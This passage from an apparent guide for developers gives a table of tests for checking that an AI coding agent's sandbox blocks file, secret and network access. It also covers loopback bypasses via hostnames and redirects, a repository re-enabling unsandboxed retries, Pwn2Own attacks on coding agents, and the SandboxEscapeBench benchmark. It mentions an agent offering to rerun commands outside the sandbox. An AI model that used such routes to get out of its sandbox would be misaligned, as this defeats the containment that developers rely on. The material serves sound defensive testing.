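Each forbidden action should first succeed in an ordinary terminal. Otherwise a failed connection might only mean that the test server is down.

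| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Create a file in the home folder, outside the clone | The command fails and no file appears |
| Read the dummy secret with a command, then with the file-reading tool | Both attempts fail |
| Print the dummy environment variable | The output is empty |
| Request a page from the unlisted host | The proxy refuses, and the host's log shows no request |
| Repeat that request without the proxy variables | The network is unreachable or the name lookup fails |
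| Open the server on 127.0.0.1 with the fetch tool | The harness refuses, and the server's log shows no request |
| Put the command tests in a script that `npm test` starts | Every result is the same as before |
| Start the agent on a spare virtual machine without bubblewrap | The agent exits before running any command |
| Install a package from the registry and save a file in the clone | Both succeed |

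The last test matters because a sandbox that blocked everything would pass the others. The server logs can show that a request reached the server even though the tool returned an error.

Anthropic recommends asking Claude to run the test commands. Developers can also type commands into Claude Code themselves, but these usually run outside the sandbox and so don't test it. If Claude offers to retry a failed command without the sandbox, the developer should decline. The `codex sandbox` command runs any program under Codex's sandbox without involving the model.

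A developer who leaves the fetch tool on should repeat the loopback test with a hostname that resolves to 127.0.0.1 and with a public page that redirects there. Passing those tests doesn't show that the tool pins addresses. The harness's developers can test that by replacing the resolver with a dummy that returns a public address the first time and a loopback address afterwards. The tool should look up the name once and connect to the public address.

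The tests are worth rerunning after each update. Before version 2.1.285, for example, a repository could re-enable unsandboxed retries that the developer had turned off in a personal settings file. The tests also catch configuration mistakes, such as an old Codex setting that disables a new permission profile. But they cover only the obvious form of each action, so they can't show how well the sandbox would resist someone looking for flaws in it.

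### How much research supports these combinations

In May 2026, the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin included coding agents for the first time. According to Rashidi, entrants had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use of the agent and could not use modes that skip permissions. They demonstrated working attacks on Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, although the makers of the first two already knew about several of the flaws in them. The results show that determined researchers can cross these agents' security boundaries, but not which combination of restrictions would have stopped them.

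Academic research doesn't answer that question either. Rashidi's survey of 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 classifies only one as egress control. That paper describes a firewall for messages between agents, which is a different problem from filtering an install script's traffic.

The survey includes five papers on isolation and six on access control, and none of them compares the two approaches on a shared benchmark. A developer therefore can't tell from them whether sandboxes or fine-grained permissions stop more attacks, or how much protection such permissions add to a sandbox. Rashidi suggests starting with two existing benchmarks. SandboxEscapeBench tests whether models can break out of deliberately weakened containers, and RedCode tests whether agents will run risky code.

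Every enforcement system in the survey also depends on a correctly written policy. In these products, a forgotten setting can leave the sandbox off or the network open, so configuration mistakes may matter as much as flaws in the mechanisms.

Rashidi did the survey alone and acknowledges that the search was not exhaustive. It seems to have missed at least one relevant paper, since Wang and Zheng's Sandlock, which restricts both files and egress, isn't among the 39. Rashidi gave each paper only one category, so the count for egress control may be too low. For example, a system that controls a browser agent's web requests counts only as isolation. Rashidi checked each paper's details against its abstract page but didn't repeat any experiments. The list of papers and categories is public, so other researchers can correct it.
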